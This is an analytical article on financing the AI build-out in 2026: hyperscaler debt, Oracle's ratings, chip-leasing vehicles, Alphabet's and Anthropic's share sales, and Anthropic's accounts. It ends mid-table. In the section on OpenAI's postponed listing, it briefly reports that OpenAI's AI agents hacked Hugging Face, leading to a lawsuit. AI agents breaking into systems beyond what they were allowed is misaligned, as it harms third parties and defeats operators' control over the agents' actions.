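The gap is also widening faster than Epoch's trends implied. Capital spending in the first nine months doubled from a year earlier, while cash flow grew 29%.

All five companies still report operating profits, but these are calculated after deducting only part of a data centre's cost each year. The companies covered the first part of the shortfall by cutting purchases of their own shares from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. This freed $68 billion but left little more to cut from share purchases. They still pay dividends of about $50 billion a year.

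The rest has to come from savings, new shares (Alphabet sold some in June) or loans. The five companies' debt grew by an amount equal to 9% of their capital spending in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026). Together they owed about $700 billion.

### Oracle

Oracle has the least room to borrow. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, largely to build capacity for OpenAI, and it plans to raise about $40 billion more this year, half of it debt. It has also signed leases of 15 to 19 years, starting between fiscal 2027 and 2029, for data centres that other companies are building. The payments add up to almost three times this year's planned capital spending. OpenAI's main contract with Oracle reportedly lasts only about five years, so if OpenAI doesn't renew it, Oracle must find another tenant or pay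 the rent itself.

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. On 9 July S&P cut Oracle from BBB to BBB–, the lowest investment-grade rating, because of rising spending, negative cash flow and dependence on a few customers. Moody's rates it one notch higher, with a negative outlook. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds. If both agencies cut Oracle below investment grade, those funds would have to sell its bonds, and Oracle would have to borrow in the smaller and more expensive market for riskier bonds.

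Investors can insure a bond against default with a credit default swap. In October the yearly price of five-year insurance on Oracle's debt reached a record 3.25% of the amount insured, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Lenders are usually assumed to recover 40% after a default. With a 60% loss, the price is fair if Oracle has a 5.4% chance of default each year (3.25 / 60), or about 24% over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit, and some investors buy Oracle's insurance as protection against a fall in AI companies generally.

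Oracle can still borrow. In July, FactSet expected Oracle to issue no more debt in 2026, but the company sold another $10 billion of bonds in early November, according to aktiencheck.de's *KI-Anleihen* (2026), a German summary of a report by the rating agency Fitch.

### The kinds of debt

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft borrow mostly by selling investment-grade bonds. The buyers lend to the whole company, so income from Amazon's shops and Meta's advertising helps to repay them even if an AI data centre loses money. This makes bonds the cheapest way to borrow.

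Companies with ratings below BBB– sell high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because default is more likely. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, sold $2 billion of these bonds in May 2025 at an interest rate of 9.25% a year.

A company like CoreWeave can often borrow more cheaply if it secures the loan on its chips. If the company stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and the income from customers' contracts. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023. Chips age quickly, so lenders usually want their money back within a few years.

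Many of these secured loans come from private credit, meaning investment funds and insurers that lend directly instead of buying bonds on a public market. These lenders can negotiate unusual terms and lend tens of billions to one project. The public learns less about these loans, so it is harder to see how much risk the lenders have taken.

The owner of a finished data centre can also securitise its leases. It transfers the buildings and rental contracts to a separate company, which sells bonds and repays them from the rent. The company typically sells several classes of bonds. The safest class receives rent first, so it pays the least interest, and buyers of the riskiest class take the first losses.

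### A chip-leasing vehicle, step by step

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company that owns one asset and borrows against it. One called AI XPV Platform is the borrower in the $34.5 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, which Google designed. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led its lenders, who also included Blackstone and several banks. It works as follows, according to Epoch AI:

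1. Anthropic agrees to lease the chip systems for five years.
2. The vehicle borrows against that lease, buys the systems and owns them.
3. Anthropic pays rent, and the vehicle uses it to pay interest and repay the loan.
4. If the rent stops, the lenders can sell the systems. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the loan.

Broadcom's guarantee is capped at $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, which takes the figure from Broadcom's quarterly report.

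UA.News reports that a second vehicle, announced on 26 October, will spend $63 billion on Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference. The table shows how a loss would be split if the vehicle still owed $50 billion, excluding any rent the lenders might later recover from Anthropic.

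| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Lenders receive | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | Nothing | $40 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 billion | $16.25 billion | $36.25 billion | $13.75 billion |
| Nothing | $36.25 billion | $36.25 billion | $13.75 billion |

The lenders bear the first losses, up to 27.5% of the debt, and Broadcom bears the rest, up to about $43 billion. That is more than a third of what Anthropic raised in its record share sale last month.

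If Anthropic defaulted, the chips would probably sell for a low price. A default would be most likely after a fall in demand for AI, when other companies would also have little use for the chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA said Google's chips would be harder to rent out again than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. Broadcom would owe payments under its guarantee while its own chip sales were falling. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, said of the deal that guarantees like this may make each loan safer while concentrating the risk in a few suppliers.

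Meta used a different structure for Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a $27 billion joint venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% and Meta owns 20%. The venture owns the buildings, power supply and cooling, and Meta rents them for four years at a time, so it can leave early. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than a guaranteed amount, Meta pays the venture the difference, up to a fixed limit. Any further loss falls first on the owners and then on the lenders.

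Hyperion's lenders have an advantage over Anthropic's because they rely on Meta, which has a high credit rating, and because buildings keep their value longer than chips. Chip makers may soon guarantee Meta's debt as well. Meta plans to sell $95 billion of securities with the support of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

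### The yearly cost of a $50 billion project

Suppose a vehicle borrows $50 billion to buy chips and repays it in equal yearly payments over the life of the chips. The payment is:

A = P × r / (1 – (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

P is the amount borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. The table uses rates of 6%, about what a strong company pays now, and 8.5%, which lenders charged on the riskiest part of the first Anthropic loan.

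| | Chips last six years | Chips last four years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% interest | $10.2 billion a year | $14.4 billion a year |
| 8.5% interest | $11.0 billion a year | $15.3 billion a year |

The higher interest rate adds less than $1 billion a year, but the shorter lifetime adds more than $4 billion, because most of each payment goes towards repaying the principal.

The chips' lifetime is also the most disputed number. Large technology companies assume that their chips last five or six years, while the investor Michael Burry and others have argued for three or four. FactSet found that rents and second-hand prices have held up well even for Nvidia models from three to six years ago, though it attributed part of this to the current shortage. If the vehicle planned on six years and the chips became worthless after four, it would still owe $18.6 billion at 6% interest.

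Chips and servers now make up around 60% of the big companies' capital spending, up from 43% in 2022. Unlike offices or warehouses, chips have to be replaced every few years to maintain the same amount of modern computing power. Part of the borrowing therefore has to recur even if total compute stops growing.

### How much lenders can supply in a year

The bond market has absorbed a rapid increase in borrowing. The five hyperscalers sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year until 2024, about $108 billion in 2025 and $277 billion between January and 11 November 2026, according to Fitch. The data firm LSEG counts $370.7 billion up to 4 November, a fifth of all US investment-grade issuance this year. The two firms probably include different currencies and types of debt, but hyperscalers' borrowing has at least doubled by either count.

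Many bond funds track an index that weights each company by the value of its bonds, so a company that borrows more automatically gets a bigger share of their money. Hyperscalers made up about 3% of US investment-grade indexes in September, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds*. Fitch expects companies in AI-related sectors, a much wider group, to account for 43% of outstanding investment-grade bonds from US non-financial companies in 2027, up from 38% in 2023.

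Lenders limit their exposure to any one company. In three quarters of its portfolio, a US mutual fund that calls itself diversified can put no more than 5% of its total assets into one company's securities. Insurers and pension funds often set lower limits. An insurer with $100 billion of bonds and a 2% limit could hold at most $10 billion from the five hyperscalers combined, and could then buy more only when old bonds matured. At the hyperscalers' current index weight, most funds are some way below such limits. The limits could matter sooner for long-term bonds, because fewer investors buy them and 28% of this year's hyperscaler debt lasts more than 20 years.

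So far investors have responded by charging more. In September AI-related companies paid 1.15 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, compared with 0.78 for the market as a whole, according to aktiencheck.de's *Unternehmensanleihen* (2026). At that premium, a typical AI-related company would have paid roughly 6.1% for a ten-year loan on 20 November, when the government's ten-year rate was about 4.98%. In early November Meta sold bonds due in 2056 at 2.2 points above the government's rate, 0.9 points more than on a similar bond in April. The increase adds $90 million a year in interest for every $10 billion borrowed, which Meta can easily afford.

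Fitch estimates that the five companies would add about $280 billion of bonds in 2027 if they borrowed a quarter of their capital spending. Goldman Sachs expects up to $420 billion, with bonds funding 35% of capital spending. Whether the market can keep up after that depends mostly on how fast capital spending grows. The table annualizes this year's nine-month cash flow and assumes it grows 29%. The first scenario uses analysts' forecasts of capital spending, $772 billion this year and $1.13 trillion in 2027, and continues that 46% growth into 2028. The second uses Epoch's 70% trend.

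| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $724 billion | $934 billion | $1,205 billion |
| Capital spending, 46% growth | $772 billion | $1,129 billion | $1,651 billion |
| Shortfall | $48 billion | $195 billion | $446 billion |
| Capital spending, 70% growth | $772 billion | $1,312 billion | $2,231 billion |
| Shortfall | $48 billion | $378 billion | $1,026 billion |

The bond market could probably supply either shortfall in 2027. The larger shortfall equals a fifth of this year's record issuance, about the share that LSEG already attributes to the hyperscalers. But a shortfall of $1 trillion in 2028 would equal more than half of this year's issuance, and the companies would have to push many other borrowers out of the market or sell a great deal of stock.

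These sums leave out dividends, the repayment of old debt, and borrowing by landlords and special-purpose vehicles. The hyperscalers have signed about $820 billion of leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centres, and the landlords will finance much of the construction with debt. Estimates of all AI-related debt issued in 2026 range from $599 billion to more than $680 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The higher figure comes from the Federal Reserve and still excludes some private deals.

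Matt Brill, who runs investment-grade lending in North America for the asset manager Invesco, suggested that credit may determine the pace of AI development (Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*). Given these numbers, this looks doubtful for 2027 but plausible for 2028.

### Warnings from regulators and rating agencies

In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that an AI crash would probably not cause a financial crisis, because companies were not funding the boom with debt. Shareholders would lose money, but banks and bondholders would be mostly safe. The hyperscalers had already begun to borrow more by then, and their bond sales have at least doubled since, so his argument is now much weaker.

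In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reported that private lenders were charging AI companies about the same interest rates as other companies, while stock-market investors expected exceptional profits from them. Its economists argued that either the lenders underestimated the risk or the shareholders overestimated the profits. Interest rates on AI companies' bonds have risen since then, which suggests that some lenders have changed their minds.

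The Bank of England has put hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes. This includes commitments that don't appear as debt in their accounts, such as future leases. The total equals more than five years of the five companies' operating cash flow. Much of it would become payable only as suppliers delivered, so the figure overstates what the companies owe now, but it is a useful measure of the commitments they could not easily escape if demand fell.

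Fund managers and company executives reply that the borrowers can afford the debt. Four of the five hyperscalers have total debt of no more than about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Victoria Fernandez of Crossmark Global Investments pointed to bond sales in which investors sought more than the companies were offering. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the company's cloud business could reach $1 trillion in revenue in as little as five years.

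These replies are convincing for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which could repay their lenders from other businesses, but much less so for Oracle and the chip-leasing vehicles, whose lenders depend on OpenAI and Anthropic paying rent. Even the stronger companies have some of this exposure. According to FactSet, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the customers on whom the whole group depends.

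The rating agencies expect the pressure to ease by the end of the decade. S&P expects the five hyperscalers and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. Fitch expects capital spending on AI to peak in 2027, after which companies may reassess their plans, and warns that new restrictions in Texas, Georgia and Ohio could delay data centres before then. Free cash flow can recover only if capital spending grows more slowly than operating cash flow. If operating cash flow keeps growing at 29% a year, growth in capital spending would have to fall well below its present rate by 2029 for S&P's forecast to come true.

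## The stock market

Companies that don't want to borrow more can sell shares instead. Between June and November 2026, SpaceX, Alphabet and Anthropic sold or announced plans to sell about $290 billion in shares.

### How much a share sale can raise

The amount a company raises is its dilution multiplied by its post-money valuation:

R = d × V

OpenAI's March 2026 round was worth $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, so d was 122/852, or 14.3%. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in November at a fully diluted valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which makes d 7.8%. (Counting only the shares already outstanding, worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, d was 10.6%.)

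If a company sells the same fraction of itself each time, the sums it raises can grow only as fast as its valuation. Anthropic sold nearly the same fraction in each of its last four share sales. The prices below, adjusted for a share split, are from *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German site aktiencheck.de.

| Date | Price per share | Money raised | New shares (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
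| September 2025 | $14.10 | $13 billion | 0.92 billion |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $30 billion | 1.16 billion |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $65 billion | 1.10 billion |
| November 2026 | $83.00 | $117.6 billion | 1.42 billion |

Anthropic raised nine times as much in the last sale as in the first but issued only about 50% more shares, so nearly all of the increase came from a higher share price. The three sales of 2026 still gave new shareholders about a fifth of the company.

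OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would need another $900 billion by December 2027 to keep tripling the total they have raised. At early December prices, OpenAI and Anthropic are together worth about $3.5 trillion, fully diluted. If they raised all the money by selling new shares at those prices, the new shares would make up 20% of the two companies. The table extends the calculation by two years, first with constant share prices and then with dilution held at 20%.

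| Year to December | New money needed | Dilution at unchanged share prices | Combined valuation needed at 20% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.9 trillion | 20% | $4.4 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 38% | $13 trillion |
| 2029 | $8.1 trillion | 53% | $40 trillion |

If prices stayed the same, today's owners would keep less than a quarter of their original stake. If dilution stayed constant instead, the two companies would be worth almost two thirds of the whole US stock market, which Heninger valued at $62 trillion. SpaceX could raise part of the money for xAI, which would lower every figure in the table but not their growth rate.

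Founders often resist dilution because it reduces their voting power as well as their ownership stake. Anthropic has largely removed this obstacle. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells. Selling shares still reduces the founders' claim on future profits.

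### SpaceX and Alphabet

SpaceX was valued at an estimated $800 billion last year and $1.25 trillion after it merged with xAI in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It listed in June at $135 a share and raised $85.7 billion in all. The price rose above $200, fell to about $108 and was back near $135 when Anthropic listed five months after SpaceX, WGCU reported.

Alphabet's sale was a different kind of test, because the company was already public and highly profitable. It announced an $80 billion sale on 1 June and raised the figure to $84.75 billion a day later, according to CNA's *Alphabet to raise $84.75 billion in upsized equity offering*. The sale had four parts:

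- $18 billion of ordinary shares
- $16.75 billion of depositary shares, which pay a fixed dividend and later turn into ordinary shares
- $10 billion of shares for the investment company Berkshire Hathaway
- $40 billion of shares that Alphabet planned to sell gradually on the market from the third quarter

So only $44.75 billion was due at once. ABC Money's *Alphabet Capital Raise Upsized to $84.75bn* (2026) reports that about $30 billion of the gradual sales would cover tax on shares Alphabet gives its employees. That money does not go directly into data centres, but it replaces cash Alphabet would otherwise have spent on the tax.

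The depositary shares cost Alphabet more than ordinary shares in the short run because they pay 6.25% a year, or about $1 billion, until May 2029. Each $1,000 of them then converts into between 2.25 and 2.82 ordinary shares, depending on the share price. If the price is below about $355, the offering price, holders get 2.82 shares and bear the loss. If it is above about $444, they get 2.25 shares and share in the gain. Buyers give up some of the possible profit in exchange for the dividend.

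Alphabet sold its ordinary shares at roughly 7% below their 29 May price, and its stock fell 3.9% on the day it disclosed the plan to sell. Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so the whole sale came to about 2% of the company. A large, established company can raise as much as SpaceX did while its owners give up very little of their stake.

### OpenAI's postponed listing and smaller round

OpenAI had expected to list in 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, put off the listing after the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, in July. In September he said it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). California sued OpenAI over the hack in November.

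Private money was meant to fill the gap, and could let OpenAI delay its listing by another one or two quarters. Investors first offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion but accepted $1.25 trillion. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion, half the $30 billion it first sought, according to the CNBC report in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. On 4 December it was still working towards $20 billion. Its banks were also offering shares to wealthy individuals and small investors, Nairametrics reported.

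Dilution can't explain the shortfall. OpenAI's first plan, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, would have diluted its owners by about 2%. Selling 14.3% of the company again, as in March, would have raised about $209 billion at the new valuation. OpenAI's owners could have accepted the sale of far more shares than investors wanted to buy at that price.

OpenAI's missed revenue target has since given buyers another reason for caution. In October, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers. On 4 December, the Wall Street Journal reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below OpenAI's internal target for the quarter. OpenAI replied that its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing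 rapidly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*.

A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Investors might accept a higher multiple for a while if they expect faster growth, but news of a stall makes that less likely. If the multiple stays the same, the valuation can triple only if revenue triples.

### The fall in technology shares

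Technology shares began to fall in October, and the worst day came on 5 November. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost 6.4%, its biggest fall since March 2020. Companies in the S&P 500, a broader index of large US companies, lost about $3 trillion of market value.

International Business Times' *Five Forces Behind Wall Street's $3 Trillion Tech Crash* lists the causes that analysts gave:

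- Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio after campaigning against rapid data centre growth, and the winner in Texas had promised to halt new construction until lawmakers passed stronger protections.
- The chip maker Qualcomm gave a weak forecast.
- Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off.
- Interest rates were rising.
- Traders saw warning signs in the pattern of recent prices.

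Explanations written the day after a crash are often guesses, but the pattern of losses supports the first explanation. Shares in companies that build data centres and rent out computing power fell most, several by more than 14%. Qualcomm's trouble explains much less of the crash, because it was mostly in phone chips and the company's forecast for data centre sales was better than analysts expected.

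By 19 November the Nasdaq was more than 11% below its level in early October. Prices then recovered for two weeks, until the report on OpenAI's revenue. On 4 December technology shares in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle, which has a $300 billion data centre contract with OpenAI, lost 9.5%, and CoreWeave lost 12.2%. Anthropic rose 4.1% on the same day, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*.

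Interest rates could hold down valuations for longer than any single report could. The US government was paying about 5% on ten-year bonds in early December, and traders put the chance of another rate rise that month at 95%. An investor who can earn 5% safely will usually pay less for profits that may arrive in the 2030s, and much of an AI company's value depends on such profits.

### Anthropic's listing

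Anthropic had to sell its shares during this market decline. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company could be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut that to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing later in the month, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after 5 November. Some considered $1.1 trillion. The 7.8% stake that Anthropic eventually sold would have raised $157 billion at a $2 trillion valuation and $86 billion at $1.1 trillion, so the amount it could raise fell by nearly half in about five weeks, with little change in its business.

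Demand then returned. On 17 November Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70–78 each, worth about $61 billion at the middle of the range. A day later it sold 980 million shares, 7.4% of those outstanding, at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that investors had asked for several times as many shares as were available. The company had set aside up to 20% of them for small investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*.

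The banks' option to buy more shares raised the public offering to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion. Anthropic announced that seven technology companies paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares. Because they had agreed to invest a fixed sum, the higher price gave them 313 million shares instead of the 351 million they would have received at $74.

The table shows the share price since then, with figures from *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) and finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) and *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). The last column multiplies each price by the 1.42 billion shares Anthropic sold.

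| Date | Share price | Value of the shares Anthropic sold |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer | $83.00 | $118 billion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $158 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $138 billion |
| 25 November, lowest | $73.85 | $105 billion |
| 25 November, close | $82.79 | $117 billion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $151 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $171 billion |

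The shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. If Anthropic had sold the shares in the public offering at that closing price, it would have raised another $15.6 billion, while the technology companies would still have paid their fixed $26 billion. But the stock fell below $83 within a week, so the offer price was probably close to what buyers would pay for so many shares at once.

By 3 December Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth $1.62 trillion. Their largest jump in price, 15.9%, came on 30 November, when the company said it would delay training its next model until January to meet safety goals and rumours of strong November revenue circulated. Investors did not treat a delay of a few weeks as a reason to sell, though one day's trading can't show how they would react to a longer delay.

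### Why the market's total value is the wrong limit

The $900 billion is only about 1.4% of the US stock market's $62 trillion value, but investors don't hold that value in cash. When one investor sells $1 billion of Microsoft shares to another to pay for Anthropic's, the first has money for Anthropic and the second has $1 billion less cash. Similarly, when falling prices erased $3 trillion of market value on 5 November, investors as a group did not pay $3 trillion to anyone.

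Cash for new shares has to come from savings, from other kinds of assets, from abroad, or from money that companies return to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks. The useful measure is therefore net issuance, the value of new shares sold minus the value of shares that companies buy back.

SpaceX and Anthropic alone sold $179 billion of shares in 2026, more than the roughly $140 billion that all US IPOs raised in 2021, the previous record year. In 2025, US IPOs raised a little over $40 billion. Both yearly totals exclude shell companies that list in order to buy another business.

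This year's three giant share sales would total $290 billion if Alphabet completes its whole programme, less than a third of the roughly $940 billion that S&P 500 companies spent buying back their own shares in 2024. All US companies together sold a little over $200 billion of new shares that year. Net issuance was therefore about –$700 billion, meaning that investors received far more cash from buybacks than they put into new shares.

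If buybacks and other share sales stayed at 2024 levels, an extra $900 billion of AI shares in a year would raise net issuance from –$700 billion to about +$200 billion. Investors would have to find new savings or sell other assets, which they rarely have to do for the US market as a whole. The five hyperscalers have also nearly stopped buying back shares so that they can pay for data centres, which leaves shareholders with less cash to put into Anthropic or OpenAI.

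Some investors have already sold shares in some AI companies to buy shares in others. Altimeter Capital, an early Anthropic investor, reduced its holdings in chip and data centre companies and asked for $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, its largest request ever. Chris Beauchamp of the trading firm IG warned that other technology shares might be the first to fall as buyers raised cash for Anthropic, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Technology shares fell around the listing, but they had already been falling for six weeks, so Anthropic's sale can explain only part of the fall.

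Investors also remember how earlier listings performed. On 18 November, eight of the year's ten largest US listings were trading below their offer prices, and the ten had an average return of –23.1%, according to Neil Wilson of Saxo Bank. Anthropic succeeded despite that record, but a company with weaker growth might have to sell its shares at a much lower price.

### Index funds and insiders' shares

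Many people own shares through index funds, which hold every company in an index in proportion to its size. When an index adds a company, the funds that track it have to buy the company's shares regardless of the price. MSCI, which compiles global indexes, added Anthropic on 30 November. Anthropic will join the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, after trading closes on 11 December, and may join the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December.

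Indexes usually count only a company's free float, the shares that the public can trade. Anthropic's 1.127 billion publicly sold shares were worth about $136 billion on 3 December, or 0.2% of a $62 trillion market. A $100 billion fund that tracked the whole market would buy about $220 million of them. If the public could trade every outstanding share, the same fund would need $2.6 billion of Anthropic's stock. The fund has no new cash, so it would sell a little of its stock in every other company to pay for the shares. The fund's purchases support Anthropic's share price, but the money goes to whoever sells the shares.

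Most of Anthropic's shares can't trade yet because of lock-ups, agreements that stop existing shareholders from selling for a fixed time after an IPO. The lock-ups end in stages. The table gives the maximum number of shares released at each main stage and their value at $121 each.

| Date | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | 315 million | $38 billion |
| 15 December | 303 million | $37 billion |
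| 5 January | 303 million | $37 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | $43 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | $43 billion |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion | $206 billion |
| After the first-quarter results, or 17 May at the latest | 3.0 billion | $363 billion |

Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists five more releases of up to 474 million shares each between the last two rows. Its list is based on a draft prospectus from before Anthropic enlarged the offering. The founders must keep most of their shares for a year.

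Holders may sell much less than these limits allow. They paid an average of $11.49 a share, though, so most would make a large profit even if the price halved. Many employees also have nearly all their wealth in one company. But Anthropic has made quick selling harder. After two early chances to sell, most employees must set the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

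Anthropic receives none of this money, but the sellers will compete with it for buyers. Up to $159 billion of shares, more than Anthropic raised in November, could reach the market between 15 December and 2 February. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such sales, or even the expectation of them, could make it harder for the company to sell more stock. Newly listed companies usually promise their banks not to issue new shares for about six months. If Anthropic made this promise, it could not sell new shares until mid-May 2027, just as the largest block of insiders' shares becomes eligible for sale.

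## Whether revenue can replace new investment

If Anthropic cannot sell new shares until May 2027, it will have to fund itself from revenue, loans and the cash it already holds. That should not be hard, because its revenue covered its spending in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs in the same quarter.

### The budget identity

The money a company spends in a year has to come from customers, from investors and lenders, or from its own savings:

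spending = revenue + new capital + cash drawn down

New capital includes loans and money from selling shares. If a company ends the year with more cash than it had at the start, the last term is negative. The difference between spending and revenue has to come from investors, lenders or savings.

In the invented example below, a company spends $50 billion in its first year, earns $40 billion and doubles its spending every year.

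| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion | |
| Revenue growing 2.5x a year | $40 billion | $100 billion | $250 billion | |
| Gap | $10 billion | None | Surplus of $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue growing 2x a year | $40 billion | $80 billion | $160 billion | |
| Gap | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $70 billion |
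| Revenue growing 1.5x a year | $40 billion | $60 billion | $90 billion | |
| Gap | $10 billion | $40 billion | $110 billion | $160 billion |

When revenue and spending both double, customers pay 80% of the bills every year, but the gap also doubles. The company can stop raising money only if revenue grows faster than spending. If spending starts at S₀ and grows by a factor of g_S a year, and revenue starts at R₀ and grows by g_R, the gap closes after this many years:

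t = ln(S₀ / R₀) / ln(g_R / g_S)

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its prospectus on 2 November. The table uses the quarterly revenue and operating results that Rijo reported, the nine-month compute cost from CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, and compute's 48% share of sales in the second quarter. The other figures are calculated by subtraction.

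| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other operating costs | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating result | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |

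Anthropic's compute costs were twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The share rose again in the third quarter because Anthropic rented expensive capacity at short notice. Excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, Anthropic still made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

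Anthropic earns much more from its current models than it spends running them. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.4 billion serving customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, according to Tom's Hardware. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and the fees that cloud companies charge for selling Claude, up from 2 cents a year earlier. Anthropic spent most of the remainder on staff and on at least $5.9 billion of compute for training, research and its own use of Claude.

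Because Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of its $141.1 billion in June, thezvi concludes that it "has spent very little money". But the $9.4 billion difference is only the part of its spending that revenue did not cover. Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, and about $17 billion in the first half of 2026. Customers paid $20.9 billion of that. (The 2025 figure is 30% higher than Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending, and it lowers the share that went on compute from 70% to 58%. Share-based pay, which takes no cash, may explain part of the difference.)

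The third quarter is a better test of whether Anthropic can cover its spending without new investment. It raised no new capital that quarter, and on 30 September it held $131.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That was almost exactly what it had held three months earlier, so the money coming in must have about equalled the money going out. Anthropic could report an operating loss and still break even in cash because the $2 billion charge for its donation programme took no cash.

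Interest on its savings also helped Anthropic's cash flow, adding more than $1 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). A single quarter's cash flow can also be unusually high if customers pay early or the company pays its suppliers late. But thezvi puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year at +$3.9 billion, so the third quarter was not an exception.

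### Why the net loss was $80.7 billion

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may exchange the loan for 100 million shares, at $10 each. If the share price rises to $50, the right to those shares is worth $5 billion. Accounting rules treat the loan as something the company owes, so its accounts show a $5 billion debt and a $4 billion loss, although no cash has left the company. The debt disappears when the investor takes the shares.

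Anthropic raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google through notes of this kind. The notes rose in value as its share price more than doubled between February and May 2026. Anthropic's charges for the notes were $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The charge for the third quarter of 2026 was another $21.9 billion. Anthropic lost $132.9 billion from its founding to June 2026, or $19.7 billion without these charges.

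The notes dilute the other owners, because the noteholders get shares worth far more than the money they lent, but dilution does not affect whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

Most of the other $8.3 billion of the half-year loss did not come from operations either, since the operating loss was only $0.7 billion. CNN Chile attributes $10.4 billion of the nine-month loss mainly to how Anthropic had to record its financing agreements with partners.

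### What Anthropic's contracts require

Anthropic's five largest compute contracts would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The site spread each contract's cost evenly over its term, except xAI's, which it counted at the full monthly rate. The table reconstructs the estimate.

| Supplier | Contract | Term | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
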